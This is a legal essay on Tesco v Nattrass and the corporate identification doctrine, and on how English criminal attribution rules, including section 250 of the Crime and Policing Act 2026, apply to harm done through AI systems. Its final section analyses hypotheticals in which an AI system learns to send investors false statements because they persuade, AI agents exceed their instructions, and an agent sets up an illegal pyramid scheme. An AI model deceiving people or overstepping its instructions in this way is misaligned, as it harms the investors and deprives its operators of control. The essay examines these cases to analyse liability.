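# Tesco v Nattrass and the identification doctrine as a model for AI liability

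## What the House of Lords decided, and where the test came from

*Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), a criminal case about the price of a packet of washing powder, is the leading English authority on when a company is itself at fault. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that a company is personally at fault only through the few people who act as the company, usually its directors and perhaps some other very senior officers. Lawyers call this rule the identification doctrine and those people the company's "directing mind and will". A shop manager was not one of them, so his carelessness did not count as Tesco's. Later cases and statutes have changed the rule's scope, but in the High Court's *The Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor* (2018), Lord Justice Davis still took it, with some qualification, as the test for when a company is guilty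 of a crime.

To convict a company of most serious crimes, a court has to find a human being whose state of mind counts as the company's. The same is true when the harm was done through an AI system, and the software cannot fill that role because it is not a human being.

Citations of the case dated 1971 and 1972 refer to the same ruling. The House of Lords heard argument on four days in February 1971 and gave its decision on 31 March, but the official law reports printed it in the 1972 Appeal Cases volume, starting at page 153.

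### A legal person without a mind

For most serious offences, the prosecution must prove that the defendant did something forbidden with a guilty state of mind (mens rea), such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. A company is a legal person that can own property, make contracts and sue, but it has no brain. It can know or intend something only through attribution, where the law treats a human being's thoughts as the company's own. As Lord Justice Davis recalled in *Barclays*, lawyers once thought that a company could not commit a common-law crime involving mens rea at all.

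Vicarious and strict liability avoid the difficulty because neither requires personal fault, meaning a wrong the defendant did by his own act and in his own state of mind. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for what another did. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a pedestrian while on his round, his employer pays damages, however well it chose and trained him. American lawyers call their version respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), a phrase English judges also use. Strict liability requires proof of the forbidden event but not of a guilty state of mind. The two often work together. When a shop assistant sells short weight, a statute may make the shop's owner guilty even if he neither knew of the sale nor wanted it.

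English civil law uses vicarious liability freely, but criminal law mostly does not. Lord Morris, one of the five judges in *Tesco*, gave the reason: "We do not punish people in criminal courts for the misdeeds of others." Lord Justice Davis explained the difference by saying that tort law, which deals with civil wrongs, is about redress, usually in money, while criminal law, strict liability aside, is about culpability.

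A company fits badly into that scheme because it can act only through other people. Before a court could find a company personally at fault, it had to decide which of those people counted as the company itself rather than as "others".

### From a fire at sea to the criminal courts

The first answer came in a civil case, *Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum*. The House of Lords (1915) had to decide who should bear the loss of 2,011 tons of benzine, a petroleum product, carried by the tank steamer *Edward Dawson*. The ship had left Novorossisk on the Black Sea for Rotterdam in 1911 with boilers that leaked salt water into their furnaces. In a North Sea gale, it could not raise enough steam to keep off the shore. It ran aground near Flushing, benzine escaped from the damaged tanks, and the vapour reached the boilers and exploded.

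Under section 502 of the Merchant Shipping Act 1894, a shipowner did not have to pay for cargo lost by fire if the loss happened "without his actual fault or privity" (privity means knowing of the fault or being a party to it). Those words excluded vicarious liability, so an owner was not liable merely for employing a careless captain. The owner in this case was a company, and a second company managed the ship for it. J. M. Lennard, a director of both, was in charge of this work, and he knew about the boilers or had the means of knowing. Counsel for the owners argued that Lennard was only an agent, and that the actual fault of a company had to be the fault of its board.

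Viscount Haldane, the Lord Chancellor, disagreed. He said that a corporation is an abstraction with neither mind nor body, so a court must look for its will in a person who may seem to be an agent but is "really the directing mind and will of the corporation". That person's fault is the company's own fault. The directing mind might be the board itself, or someone to whom the company's constitution gave authority alongside the board.

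The House did not positively find that Lennard was the directing mind. The owners had to prove that they were not at fault, and they lost because they failed to do so. Lennard did not testify, and nobody produced the company's articles of association (its internal constitution). The phrase "directing mind", on which a branch of criminal law now rests, comes from this ruling about the burden of proof in a cargo claim.

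Criminal courts took up the idea that a company could have a guilty mind in three cases reported in 1944. In *DPP v Kent and Sussex Contractors*, a company's transport manager signed a wartime fuel-rationing return that he knew was false. The charges required knowledge and an intent to deceive. According to a case summary from Tax Management India, a legal information service, the magistrates dismissed the charges because they accepted that a company could not have such a state of mind, but the higher court sent the case back to them. Extracts from the judgments on TaxTMI explain that a company could apply for petrol coupons only through human agents, so the law imputed the knowledge and intention of the responsible agents to the company. One of the judges described a company's liability as "in all cases a vicarious liability for the act of other persons", a description Lord Reid later rejected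 in *Tesco*.

*R v ICR Haulage* extended the idea from wartime regulations to a common-law crime, conspiracy to defraud. The prosecution alleged that the company's managing director and others had agreed to bill a customer for more hard core (rubble for building work) than the lorries delivered. The company asked the trial judge to quash the indictment against it, but he refused. After a twelve-day trial, the jury convicted the company, its managing director, two of its drivers and three other people, according to the extract on TaxTMI. The Court of Criminal Appeal upheld the company's conviction on the basis that the managing director's fraud was "the fraud of the company" (quoted by Tax Management India).

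In *Moore v I Bresler Ltd*, the oddest of the three cases, company officers sent in false purchase-tax returns to hide their own theft from the company. The court still attributed their dishonesty to the company and held it guilty of the fraud, even though it was also the victim, because making the returns was within the officers' authority.

These cases established that a company could have mens rea, but not whose state of mind counted as the company's. The answer is clear for a managing director but not for a transport manager. The court in *ICR Haulage* said only that it depended on the nature of the charge, the position of the officer or agent, and the other circumstances.

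In 1956 the Court of Appeal decided *HL Bolton (Engineering) Co Ltd v TJ Graham and Sons Ltd*, a dispute over a business lease. The landlord could refuse to renew if it intended to occupy the premises, and since the landlord was a company, the court had to decide how a company can intend something. Lord Justice Denning compared a company to a person's body, in which a "brain and nerve centre" gives the directions and the hands carry them out. He said that some of its people are "nothing more than hands to do the work", while directors and managers represent its mind and will, and their state of mind is the company's. He cited Haldane's speech and *ICR Haulage* and said that the same held in criminal law.

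Denning had said "directors and managers". The man in charge of a supermarket is, after all, a manager.

### Washing powder in Northwich

In September 1969 Tesco was selling special giant-size packets of Radiant washing powder for 2s 11d (two shillings and eleven pence) instead of the usual 3s 11d. A poster in the window of its shop in Northwich, Cheshire, advertised the lower price. On the evening of 25 September an assistant, Miss Rogers, found that no special packets remained on display. She filled the shelf with ordinary ones at 3s 11d and did not tell the manager, Mr Clement, who mistakenly believed that four empty cases were still full of special packets.

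Tesco required Clement to check the special offers and to log the result in a book. On the morning of the 26th he wrote "All special offers O.K." without having looked at the soap powder. At about ten o'clock Thomas Coane, an old-age pensioner, came in for a packet at 2s 11d, could not find one, paid 3s 11d and complained at once to the local inspector of weights and measures. The inspector was in the shop by twenty past ten. (The log's entries for the earlier days of that week, all to the same cheerful effect, date from after the complaint.)

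Tesco argued that it had done everything a careful company could do. Clement had long experience in the food trade. Tesco had sent him on a six-day management course and a half-day course about the Trade Descriptions Act 1968, the statute at issue. It had also sent him price lists, instructions for this promotion, four notices about the Act in 1969 alone, and a store manual with a section on complying with it. A branch inspector, who had six to eight shops and no duties except supervision, visited every week. An area controller, responsible for about 24 shops, came less often, and a regional director, who answered to the board, came occasionally. Three layers of management therefore separated the board from Clement, who had about 60 staff in one of several hundred shops.

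The local lay magistrates convicted Tesco and fined it £25, plus 15 guineas for the prosecutor's advocate. The principle mattered far more than the fine to a chain of that size, and Tesco appealed.

### Whose care counted

Section 11(2) of the 1968 Act made it an offence to offer goods while giving any indication likely to suggest a price lower than the real one. Liability was strict, so the prosecutor had to prove the poster and the price, but not that anyone at Tesco knew about the mismatch or meant to cheat. Tesco was the seller, and its staff had made the offer on its behalf, so on the face of it Tesco had committed the offence. Nobody disputed this by the time the case reached the House of Lords.

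Tesco's remaining defence was due diligence, under section 24. Tesco had to prove two things. The first was that the offence was due to one of several listed causes, including a mistake, an accident, or "the act or default of another person". The second was that "he", the person charged, "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to prevent such an offence by himself or anyone under his control. A defendant who blamed another person had to give the prosecutor notice before the hearing, and Tesco did so, naming Clement.

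The justices were satisfied that Tesco had been diligent, but convicted it because they held that Clement was not "another person", since he stood for the company when supervising his staff. The Divisional Court, which heard the first appeal, upheld the conviction but disagreed with the justices on both points. It thought Clement was obviously another person, but that Tesco had delegated to him its duty to be careful in that shop, so his carelessness meant the company had not been diligent.

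Precedent supported the Divisional Court. In *R. C. Hammett Ltd v London County Council* (1933), the judges had in effect required an employer to show diligence by every supervisor above the employee who broke the law. In *Series v Poole* (1967), the holder of a haulage licence had lost because the secretary he had told to check his driver's records had stopped checking them properly. Lord Reid said the real issue was whether those cases were right, which depended on whether the word "he" meant only the accused or also everyone who supervised anyone on his behalf.

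All five judges took it to mean the accused alone. Lord Reid found nothing in the wording to support the wider reading, and he saw no sense in a rule that excused an employer when the person at the till was careless but not when that person's supervisor was. Lord Diplock rejected the delegation theory. He reasoned that an employer with hundreds of shops cannot supervise each one himself, so appointing supervisors is one of the reasonable steps open to him, and in taking it he performs his duty of care rather than delegating it. If he then had to answer for every supervisor's lapse, the defence would be almost worthless.

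A smaller question remained, which arose only because the defendant was a company. "He" meant Tesco, so the judges had to decide whose care counted as Tesco's. Section 20 of the Act exposed any "director, manager, secretary or other similar officer" to prosecution alongside the company, and several of the judges took this list as a guide to which people are the company. "Manager" in that list meant someone who manages the company's affairs, which Clement did not. Clement was therefore "another person", and the justices had already found that Tesco itself had been diligent. The House allowed the appeal and quashed the conviction.

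### Acting "as the company"

In the passage that made the case famous, Lord Reid said that a living person has a mind that can know, intend or be negligent, and hands to carry out his intentions. A corporation has neither and must act through living people. When the right person acts, he is not acting *for* the company but "as the company". His mind is the company's mind, and if it is a guilty mind, "that guilt is the guilt of the company". Lord Reid stressed that this liability is not vicarious. Anyone who does not act as the company is its servant or agent, and the company can be liable for that person's acts only vicariously or under a statute.

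The board, the managing director and "perhaps other superior officers" ordinarily act as the company. Their subordinates do not, even when their orders leave them some discretion. Lord Reid thought that people had misread Denning by stretching the "brain" to cover every employee who does brain work. He accepted, however, that a board may delegate part of its management to someone with full discretion to act independently of its instructions, and that the delegate also acts as the company within that part. Tesco's board had set up a chain of command and stayed in control of it rather than delegating in this way, and Clement took orders from everyone above him.

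Lord Reid also clarified the 1944 cases. He said that once the facts are known, whether a person counts as the company is a question of law, on which the judge must direct the jury. *ICR Haulage* had suggested that the nature of the charge could matter, but he saw no reason why it should, since a person who counts as the company does so whether the offence is trivial or serious.

This reasoning reflected Lord Reid's concern that offences without mens rea led to the conviction of people who had done nothing wrong, an injustice that he said "brings the law into disrepute". Judges had invented these offences, he recalled, because many trading laws were impossible to enforce if the prosecutor had to prove what a distant owner knew. He read due diligence defences as Parliament's remedy for the injustice, a way to separate the blameworthy from the blameless. Counsel for the prosecutor argued that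 convicting even a careful employer protects the public by making him try harder. Lord Reid asked, "But if he has done all he can how can he do more?" He suspected that the argument came from a fear that magistrates were too easily impressed, and he warned them that "a paper scheme and perfunctory efforts to enforce it" would not amount to diligence.

The prosecution had a better argument. Its counsel imagined three supermarkets in neighbouring towns, each with 60 staff. The first is run by its owner, the second by the managing director of the small company that owns it, and the third belongs to Tesco. All three shops make the same mistake because the person in charge is careless in the same way. The first two defendants would be guilty and Tesco would not be, which meant "one law for the rich and another for the poor". Lord Reid answered that the small shopkeeper's true counterpart was Clement,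 who could himself be prosecuted. That answer works if the aim is to punish the careless individual, but it is much less satisfying for anyone who thinks the business that took Mr Coane's extra shilling should answer for it. It also means that a company becomes harder to convict with every layer of management it adds beneath the board.

Members of Parliament saw the difficulty within weeks. Hansard (1971), the record of parliamentary debates, records that on 10 May Mr Fletcher-Cooke told the government that nobody had imagined, when the bill was going through, that a large concern could escape by blaming one of its managers. The minister, Mr Ridley, refused to amend the Act. He said the defence was there in plain words and, in effect, that prosecutors should pursue the guilty person rather than anyone handy. Another member, Mr Price, asked what would become of the Factories Act if the target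 were always the man at the point of the offence, since the main culprits might then get away altogether.

### A case about care, with a theory about guilt

On a strict view, *Tesco* decided only who must have been careful before an employer can use a due diligence defence. It decided nothing about mens rea, which the offence did not require, and nobody accused Clement of dishonesty. Most of the House's reasoning does not depend on the employer being a company. The defendant in *Series v Poole* was an individual, and the Lords thought that decision wrong too. An individual who owned every Tesco shop and supervised them equally well would have been acquitted on the same grounds. Viscount Dilhorne pointed out that whether a company has been diligent is "a very different question" from its criminal responsibility for what its servants do.

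The case's authority on guilty minds comes instead from the general terms in which Lord Reid and Lord Diplock wrote. Lord Reid's account of corporate personality covers knowledge and intention as well as negligence. Lord Diplock reasoned that due diligence is the converse of negligence, and that negligence is a "reprehensible state of mind", so asking whether a company was diligent means asking about its mind. He then invoked the principle that criminal law does not ascribe an agent's state of mind to his principal, and concluded that only the minds of the people who *are* the company count. He identified those people by looking to the company's constitution, which was a stricter test than Lord Reid's.

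Later judges applied the theory to cases very different from *Tesco*, which concerned the price of washing powder. When the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud in England, tried to charge Barclays over the way it raised money in the 2008 banking crisis, the charges depended on proving dishonesty at the top of a global bank. Lord Justice Davis noted that *Tesco* was a regulatory case about a statutory defence, but he still used it as his starting point.

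## How a court decides whose mind is the company's

If an offence requires no guilty state of mind, an employee's act is usually enough to convict the company, and the court must decide whose mind counts only if the company pleads a defence such as Tesco's. The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022), an options paper from the body that advises the government on law reform, reports over 5,000 convictions of companies and other non-human defendants in the year to September 2020, about 0.6% of all convictions. Many were for strict liability offences of this kind, such as breaches of environmental or trading rules.

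If an offence requires mens rea, a prosecutor can now attribute the offence to a company in two general ways. One is the common-law identification doctrine. The other is section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which makes an organisation guilty of its senior managers' offences. A few other offences, designed for organisations, do not require this attribution.

### Five speeches, several tests

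All five judges who heard *Tesco* in the House of Lords agreed that Clement, the Northwich shop manager, did not count as the company. That was enough to decide the appeal, so they did not have to agree on who did, and their speeches differ on the point.

Lord Reid looked at the work a person does, so he treated a person's mind as the company's if they were in top management or if the board had given them full discretion over part of its functions.

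A company gets its powers from its constitution, so Lord Diplock thought that was "the obvious and the only place to look" for the people who exercise them. The standard articles of association of the day put the directors in charge of the business and let them confer their powers on a managing director. On his test, a person's mind is the company's if the articles entrust him with the company's powers, or if the directors or shareholders do so by a decision under the articles. Nobody had produced Tesco's own articles, but Lord Diplock thought Clement's post was plainly too junior for the board to have shared its powers with him.

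Viscount Dilhorne cared more about who was in charge in fact. For him, a person counts if they actually control all or part of the company's operations and are not under anyone else's orders in doing so. Lord Pearson considered the company's constitution but also accepted that the directors could make someone its "alter ego" by giving them full control of a section of the business. (Lord Reid disliked the phrase, because a person who acts as the company is not its *other* self.) Lord Morris saw Clement as a cog in a machine that other people had devised, and his duties did not involve managing the company.

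These tests give the same result for most managing directors and most shop managers, but not for everyone in between. Suppose a board lets an executive run an overseas division for years without instructions, but never formally gives him any of its powers. Viscount Dilhorne would probably treat him as the company and Lord Diplock would not. Under Lord Reid's test, it depends on whether the board's silence amounts to a grant of full discretion. The judges also disagreed about *HL Bolton*, the 1956 lease case, which Lord Reid understood to be about managers who ran the business because the directors met only once a year, and Lord Diplock thought was about directors who held the company's powers under its articles.

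### When a statute points to someone else

Lord Reid thought the nature of the charge made no difference, but Lord Diplock accepted that some criminal statutes, properly interpreted, might make a company responsible for the acts of people who did not meet his test. In 1995 Lord Hoffmann developed a general theory along those lines in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission*, an appeal from New Zealand to the Privy Council.

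Meridian was an investment manager. In 1990 its chief investment officer and a colleague used funds under its management to buy a large stake in a listed New Zealand company, without telling the board. New Zealand law required anyone who acquired 5% or more of such a company to disclose the holding as soon as they knew, or ought to have known, about it. The two employees knew about the stake but Meridian did not disclose it, so the court had to decide whether their knowledge counted as Meridian's.

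Lord Hoffmann started with the company's constitution and general company law, under which, for example, a board resolution is a decision of the company. He then turned to the ordinary rules of agency and vicarious liability. Sometimes neither is enough, because a rule requires an act or state of mind of the company itself. A court must then work out whose act or knowledge the legislature meant to count for that particular rule. The disclosure law was meant to ensure the market quickly learned who was buying. If only the board's knowledge counted, a company could escape the duty by having a board that paid little attention to its investment managers. The knowledge of the person with authority to make the purchase therefore counted as the company's, and Meridian had broken the law.

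On this approach, the same employee can count as the company under one statute and not under another, which Lord Reid had denied. Lord Hoffmann reread *Tesco* as a decision about what Parliament wanted from a due diligence defence in a consumer statute. But he did not think every authorised employee's state of mind would count. A company that authorises someone to drive a lorry, for example, is not automatically guilty of manslaughter if he kills somebody by reckless driving.

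English criminal courts have kept both approaches, with the directing mind as the default. After seven people died in the Southall rail crash of 1997, the Court of Appeal held in 2000 that a company could not commit manslaughter by gross negligence without an identifiable guilty individual. It treated *Meridian* as an additional rule for particular statutes. The Law Commission similarly said that the identification doctrine applies unless a statute displaces it expressly or by necessary implication. To use Lord Hoffmann's approach, a prosecutor therefore has to find something in the offence that requiring a directing mind would defeat. This is much harder for general crimes such as fraud, which apply to everybody, than for a duty to disclose shareholdings.

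### Why large companies escaped

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open because the crewman who should have closed them was asleep. It capsized and 193 people died. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. The prosecution of P&O European Ferries established that a company could commit manslaughter, but in 1990 the judge directed the jury to acquit P&O and its most senior co-defendants. The evidence did not show that anyone senior enough to count as the company was personally guilty, and the prosecutor could not combine several people's smaller failings into one guilty mind.

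In 1994, OLL Ltd, a small firm that ran an outdoor activity centre, became the first English company convicted of manslaughter. Four teenagers had died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The managing director, Peter Kite, ran the business closely, and two former instructors had warned him in writing about safety. He was plainly the company's directing mind, so his guilt was also OLL's. At P&O, by contrast, there were many people between the directors and the crew responsible for closing the bow doors.

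That cannot explain *Barclays*, where the accused included the bank's chief executive and its group finance director. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) alleged that the bank's agreements to buy services from Qatari entities were a sham. Red Lion Chambers' *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026), a seminar note and commentary by London barristers, summarises the 2018 ruling. Lord Justice Davis held that high status was not enough. He had to look at the authority the bank had given each person over the particular function that made up the alleged crime. The prosecution had not shown that the executives had entire authority to do the deal, so none of them was the directing mind and will for that purpose. The board might have been, but on the prosecution's own case it did not know the true nature of the arrangements.

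The Law Commission concluded that the ruling was consistent with *Tesco* on a strict legal analysis, although it surprised people who had assumed that a chief executive must count as the company's mind. According to Red Lion Chambers' summary, the Commission criticised the doctrine for working more easily against small companies and for being hard to predict. It also pointed out that companies with complex structures and less involved boards were less likely to be held liable. Lord Hoffmann had worried in *Meridian* about the incentive this creates.

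When Mr Fletcher-Cooke raised part of this problem in Parliament in May 1971, another member, Dr Gilbert, reported "grave concern in the public mind", according to Hansard. The minister, Mr Ridley, answered that it was "a perfectly natural rule of justice" not to charge people without some reason to believe that they had committed an offence. His answer resembles Lord Morris's principle that people should not be punished for others' misdeeds. Lord Diplock added an economic argument that consumers in general might pay higher prices if the law ignored cost in deciding what precautions employers must take.

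The principle is a good reason not to treat every employee's crime as the company's, but a much weaker reason to draw the line as high as *Barclays* did. A chief executive raising money for his bank is hardly "another person" in the way Clement was. The ruling also lets a board affect whose guilt counts by choosing which approvals to keep for itself.

### Offences that avoid the doctrine

Parliament first changed the law for deaths, through the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Under the Act, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care. The conduct of senior management must be a substantial element in the breach. Prosecutors can combine the failings of several senior managers, which they could not do against P&O, so they do not have to find one guilty individual.

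Parliament has created failure-to-prevent offences for some economic crimes. An organisation commits one when a person associated with it, such as an employee or agent, commits a listed crime and it lacked adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent this. The court does not need to attribute anyone's state of mind to the company, because the company's offence is failing to prevent the crime. *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, traces these offences from bribery in 2010 through the facilitation of tax evasion in 2017 to fraud in 2023. Victoria Fitzpatrick of the SFO told the Red Lion Chambers seminar that the bribery offence had brought the Treasury more than £1 billion since 2015. The money came through deferred prosecution agreements, in which a prosecutor suspends a case on conditions that a judge has approved.

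The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 also changed attribution. From 26 December 2023, section 196 made an organisation guilty of fraud, bribery, money laundering and other listed economic crimes if a senior manager committed them within the scope of his authority. Section 250 has since replaced it, but section 196 still matters for conduct that took place while it was in force.

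### Section 250

Since 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has extended the rule to every offence under the law of England and Wales, Scotland or Northern Ireland. If a senior manager commits an offence while "acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority", the organisation commits it too. The prosecutor therefore has to prove that a single senior manager committed the offence, including any mens rea, while acting within that authority.

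A senior manager is someone who "plays a significant role" in deciding how to manage or organise "the whole or a substantial part" of the organisation's activities, or in actually managing or organising them. According to the UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes to the Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), this definition comes from the 2007 Act and depends on a person's role and responsibilities, not on his formal title. Baker McKenzie's *The new senior manager test* (2026), another law firm's guide, likewise stresses influence over how the business runs. A chief executive would almost certainly qualify even if the board kept the last word on a particular deal, so the obstacle in *Barclays* would disappear. (The bank might still have escaped, since the executives who stood trial won acquittals.)

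The definition is less helpful for people lower down the company, because the Act does not define "significant" or "substantial". Fitzpatrick and Tom Forster KC, who chaired the Red Lion Chambers seminar, acknowledged that these elements would not be simple to prove. Prosecutors will probably have to go through as much material about a person's position as they did under the old doctrine.

The authority condition can be met even if the company never authorised a crime. According to the law firm Travers Smith, under the government's notes it is enough that the manager was authorised to do acts of that type, or that someone in his position would ordinarily do them. A finance chief who lies about the company's accounts is an easy case. In written evidence to Parliament, Professor Sarch and Ms Reid raised the harder case of a senior manager who drives dangerously between meetings. The Law Commission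 had proposed to avoid such arguments by leaving out the authority condition and requiring only that the senior manager engaged in, authorised or permitted the conduct.

Lawyers also disagree about crimes against the company. Osborne Clarke, another firm, says a company can be liable for its senior manager's crime even when the company is the victim. Travers Smith treats that as unsettled. The 1944 decision in *Moore v I Bresler* offers some support for liability, although the charge there concerned the false tax returns that hid the officers' theft, not the theft itself.

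The territorial exception applies only if all the conduct took place outside the United Kingdom and the organisation would not have committed the offence if it had carried out that conduct itself. For example, a British manager of a French company who pays a bribe entirely in Italy can be guilty under English law because he is British, but the exception protects the company if it has no comparable connection to the United Kingdom. A British company would not be protected, because the bribery law applies to its conduct abroad.

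Section 250 contains no procedures defence, so a company with exemplary training and controls is still guilty if a senior manager commits an offence within the section's terms. Good controls may still persuade a prosecutor that a case is not in the public interest. Prosecutors also need not show that the manager meant to benefit the company. In this respect section 250 is harsher than the American version of respondeat superior, which covers far more employees but, as Slaughter and May point out, requires that intention.

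Section 250 repeals the 2023 attribution rules but leaves the common-law identification doctrine in place. The Explanatory Notes describe the section as a new route to liability that neither replaces nor amends the old one. Almost anyone who is a directing mind will also be a senior manager, so prosecutors will mostly need the older test for conduct that predates the section. The test may also still matter when a company pleads due diligence, the issue decided in *Tesco*, because section 250 makes a senior manager's offence the organisation's but does not settle whose care counts as the company's.

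Nobody yet knows how broadly judges will interpret the new terms. Red Lion Chambers reported in July 2026 that there had been no first-instance cases under the 2023 version. The law firm Willkie, writing after section 250 came into force, described the senior manager test as untested in court and expected prosecutors to update their guidance. Section 250 applies only to conduct since 29 June 2026, so the first ruling on it may not come soon.

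### Tesco's ladder, rung by rung

Suppose it were a crime to knowingly advertise a false price, and one person in Tesco's chain of command committed it in the course of his job while everyone else was honest and careful. The table assumes that Tesco owned about 800 shops, the figure Viscount Dilhorne had heard.

| Who knew and committed the offence | Is Tesco guilty at common law? | Is Tesco guilty under section 250? |
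|---|---|---|
| Shop manager: one shop | No | Almost certainly not |
| Branch inspector: six to eight shops | No | Almost certainly not |
| Area controller: about 24 shops | No | Probably not, with about 3% of the shops |
| Regional director | No, unless the board gave him full discretion | Probably, if his region is a substantial part of the business |
| Board of directors | Yes, if the board knew as a body; usually yes for the managing director | Yes, for any director with a significant role in running the business |

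The tests are most likely to give different answers for the regional director. Despite his title, he ranked below the board, and Lord Reid said the board had stayed in control of its regional supervisors. He would also fail Viscount Dilhorne's test if he took orders from the board. Under section 250, those orders matter much less than the size of his job. The justices found that at least 250 of the shops were in the North, but they did not find how many any one regional director ran. If he ran them all, he managed nearly a third of the chain. Slaughter and May include regional managers among the people the section's definition could cover.

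Board membership does not always make a director's mind the company's. After *Barclays*, a court applying the common-law test would have to check whether even the managing director had full authority over price advertising. A non-executive director who interfered in it on his own might not count under either test.

The size of the company still matters under section 250. If Clement managed one shop in a chain of three, he would manage a third of the business and might well be a senior manager, although he would still not be the directing mind if he took orders from the owner. In a chain of 800 shops, the company would not be guilty even if he did the same job and told the same lie.

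Both tests also require the same person to have the guilty knowledge and do the prohibited act. If a branch inspector knows that only the 3s 11d packets are left, and a regional director who does not know this orders the 2s 11d poster, neither has knowingly advertised a false price. Tesco is not guilty under either test, even though its staff together knew all the relevant facts.

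## Applying the tests to harm done through an AI system

An AI system is not a legal person in English law, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and a court has to look for a human or company to hold responsible for harm done through it. The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) warns that this could leave liability gaps, in which an AI system causes harm and no human or company is legally liable. It adds that such a gap is not always a fault in the law, since people also cause plenty of harm for which nobody is liable.

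### The false statements to investors

The Law Commission's main example in criminal law is a company that uses an autonomous AI system for all its communications with investors and potential investors. The system adapts with use and starts making false statements about the company's products because these persuade more people to sign agreements. It writes and sends the messages without human input or review, and the company's employees do not know that the statements are false.

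Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement, either intending to induce someone to enter into certain investment agreements or being reckless about whether the statement may induce them to do so. The prosecutor should have little trouble with inducement, since the system was used partly to persuade investors. It is harder to prove knowledge of the falsehood or recklessness about it.

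Knowledge is hard to prove because nobody read the messages. The company knew the system was writing to investors, but not what any particular message said. Recklessness requires a person to be aware of a risk and to take it unreasonably, so it is not enough that a sensible person would have noticed the risk. The Law Commission points out that people at the company might not have foreseen how the system would adapt. They might also have thought the developers' training and testing made false statements so unlikely that it was reasonable to use the system.

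Negligence is easier to prove than recklessness because it covers risks that a company ought to have known about, even if it didn't. In another of the Law Commission's examples, a thoroughly tested household robot injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can work out why. Even a very small risk can be foreseeable in negligence, and nobody has to foresee exactly how the harm will come about. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that, because incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions have been published, a company using an agent "knows or ought to know" that such harm is possible.

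Still, recklessness may be easier to prove than the investor example suggests. The prosecutor must show that someone was aware of a risk that some messages would be false, but not that anyone was aware of a particular false message. The Law Commission calls it well known that AI systems "hallucinate", producing false information, often in a credible form. An executive who removed every human check from investor correspondence would struggle to convince a jury that he had never thought of this risk. The argument would then be over whether the risk was reasonable to take. But the prosecutor would have proved only the executive's awareness, and would still have to attribute it to the company.

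### Four versions of the example

The Law Commission wrote before section 250 became law, and it gave only one version of its example. The four versions below change the facts and concern conduct since 29 June 2026. Their results come from applying the rules already described, not from any decided case. The results depend on two assumptions, that the risk was unreasonable and that whoever put the system to work "made" the statements it sent.

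A company cannot be guilty of failing to prevent a section 89 offence, because section 89 is not on the list of crimes covered by the failure-to-prevent fraud offence in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. The same facts might still amount to a listed crime, most likely fraud by false representation under the Fraud Act 2006. That crime requires dishonesty, an intention to make a gain or cause a loss, and knowledge that the statement is or might be untrue. The last column of the table concerns that crime and assumes a large organisation, because the failure-to-prevent offence does not apply to smaller ones.

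| Who foresaw the false statements | Guilty under section 89 at common law? | Guilty under section 89 through section 250? | Guilty of failing to prevent fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | No | No |
| A junior engineer, who saw them in testing | No | No | Only if the engineer committed fraud and the company lacked reasonable procedures |
| A senior manager, who deployed the system anyway | Only if the manager had full authority over this function | Yes | Yes, if the manager committed fraud and the company lacked reasonable procedures |
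| The board, which approved that choice | Yes | Yes, through any director who is a senior manager | Yes, if a director committed fraud; a procedures defence would be very hard to prove |

If nobody foresaw the falsehoods, no human has committed an offence, so there is nothing to attribute. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a similar case in which a user tells an AI agent to make lots of money and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, and the people the agent hired may not have known they were helping with one.

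The junior engineer did know something. Suppose she saw the system invent a fund's past returns during a test and did not tell anyone. She is neither a directing mind nor a senior manager. She has probably not committed an offence either, since she neither sent the statements nor decided to use the system. If the manager who launched it never heard about the test, the prosecutor cannot add her knowledge to his act. (If he left her report unopened because he suspected what was in it, a court could treat him as knowing.)

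The result changes if the engineer released the system herself, knowing that it would send false figures and wanting the company to profit. She may then be guilty of fraud. If she is, the company is guilty of failing to prevent it, because an employee is an "associated person", unless the company had reasonable procedures or could not reasonably have been expected to have any. This is the only one of the three routes by which a junior employee's crime can make the company guilty.

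The software cannot be an associated person. The 2023 Act covers employees, agents, subsidiaries and other persons who perform services for or on behalf of the organisation. The associated person must also have committed the fraud. Developers call many of these systems "agents", but in law an agent is a person. An outside contractor who used the system to write to investors on the company's behalf could be an associated person.

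The 2026 reform makes the most difference in the third version. At common law, the prosecutor would have to show that the manager had full authority over investor communications, which is the same problem as in *Barclays*. Under section 250, it is enough that he was a senior manager and deployed the system within the scope of his authority. Offences by more people can now be attributed to the company, but one of those people still has to commit the offence.

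In the senior manager and board versions, the individual's guilt comes first and the company's follows from it. *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (Singh and Singh, 2025), which compares how different legal systems treat false environmental claims produced with AI, reverses this order in one passage, where it says that the identification doctrine "holds corporate officers personally liable for corporate crimes". The doctrine does not make officers liable. An officer is liable for his own crime, or under a separate provision such as section 20 of the Trade Descriptions Act. The paper describes the rule correctly elsewhere, and it is right that a prosecution may fail if no officer is culpable. But a reader who relied on the mistaken passage would start with the company's guilt and ask which officers shared it, even though the company may not be guilty when the false claim came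 from an AI system.

### Who made the statement?

The Law Commission assumed that the company "made" the statements its system sent. The closest thing to guidance on that point is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led body that explains how English law applies to new technology. Six lawyers drafted the statement, which covers non-deliberate harm and does not bind the courts.

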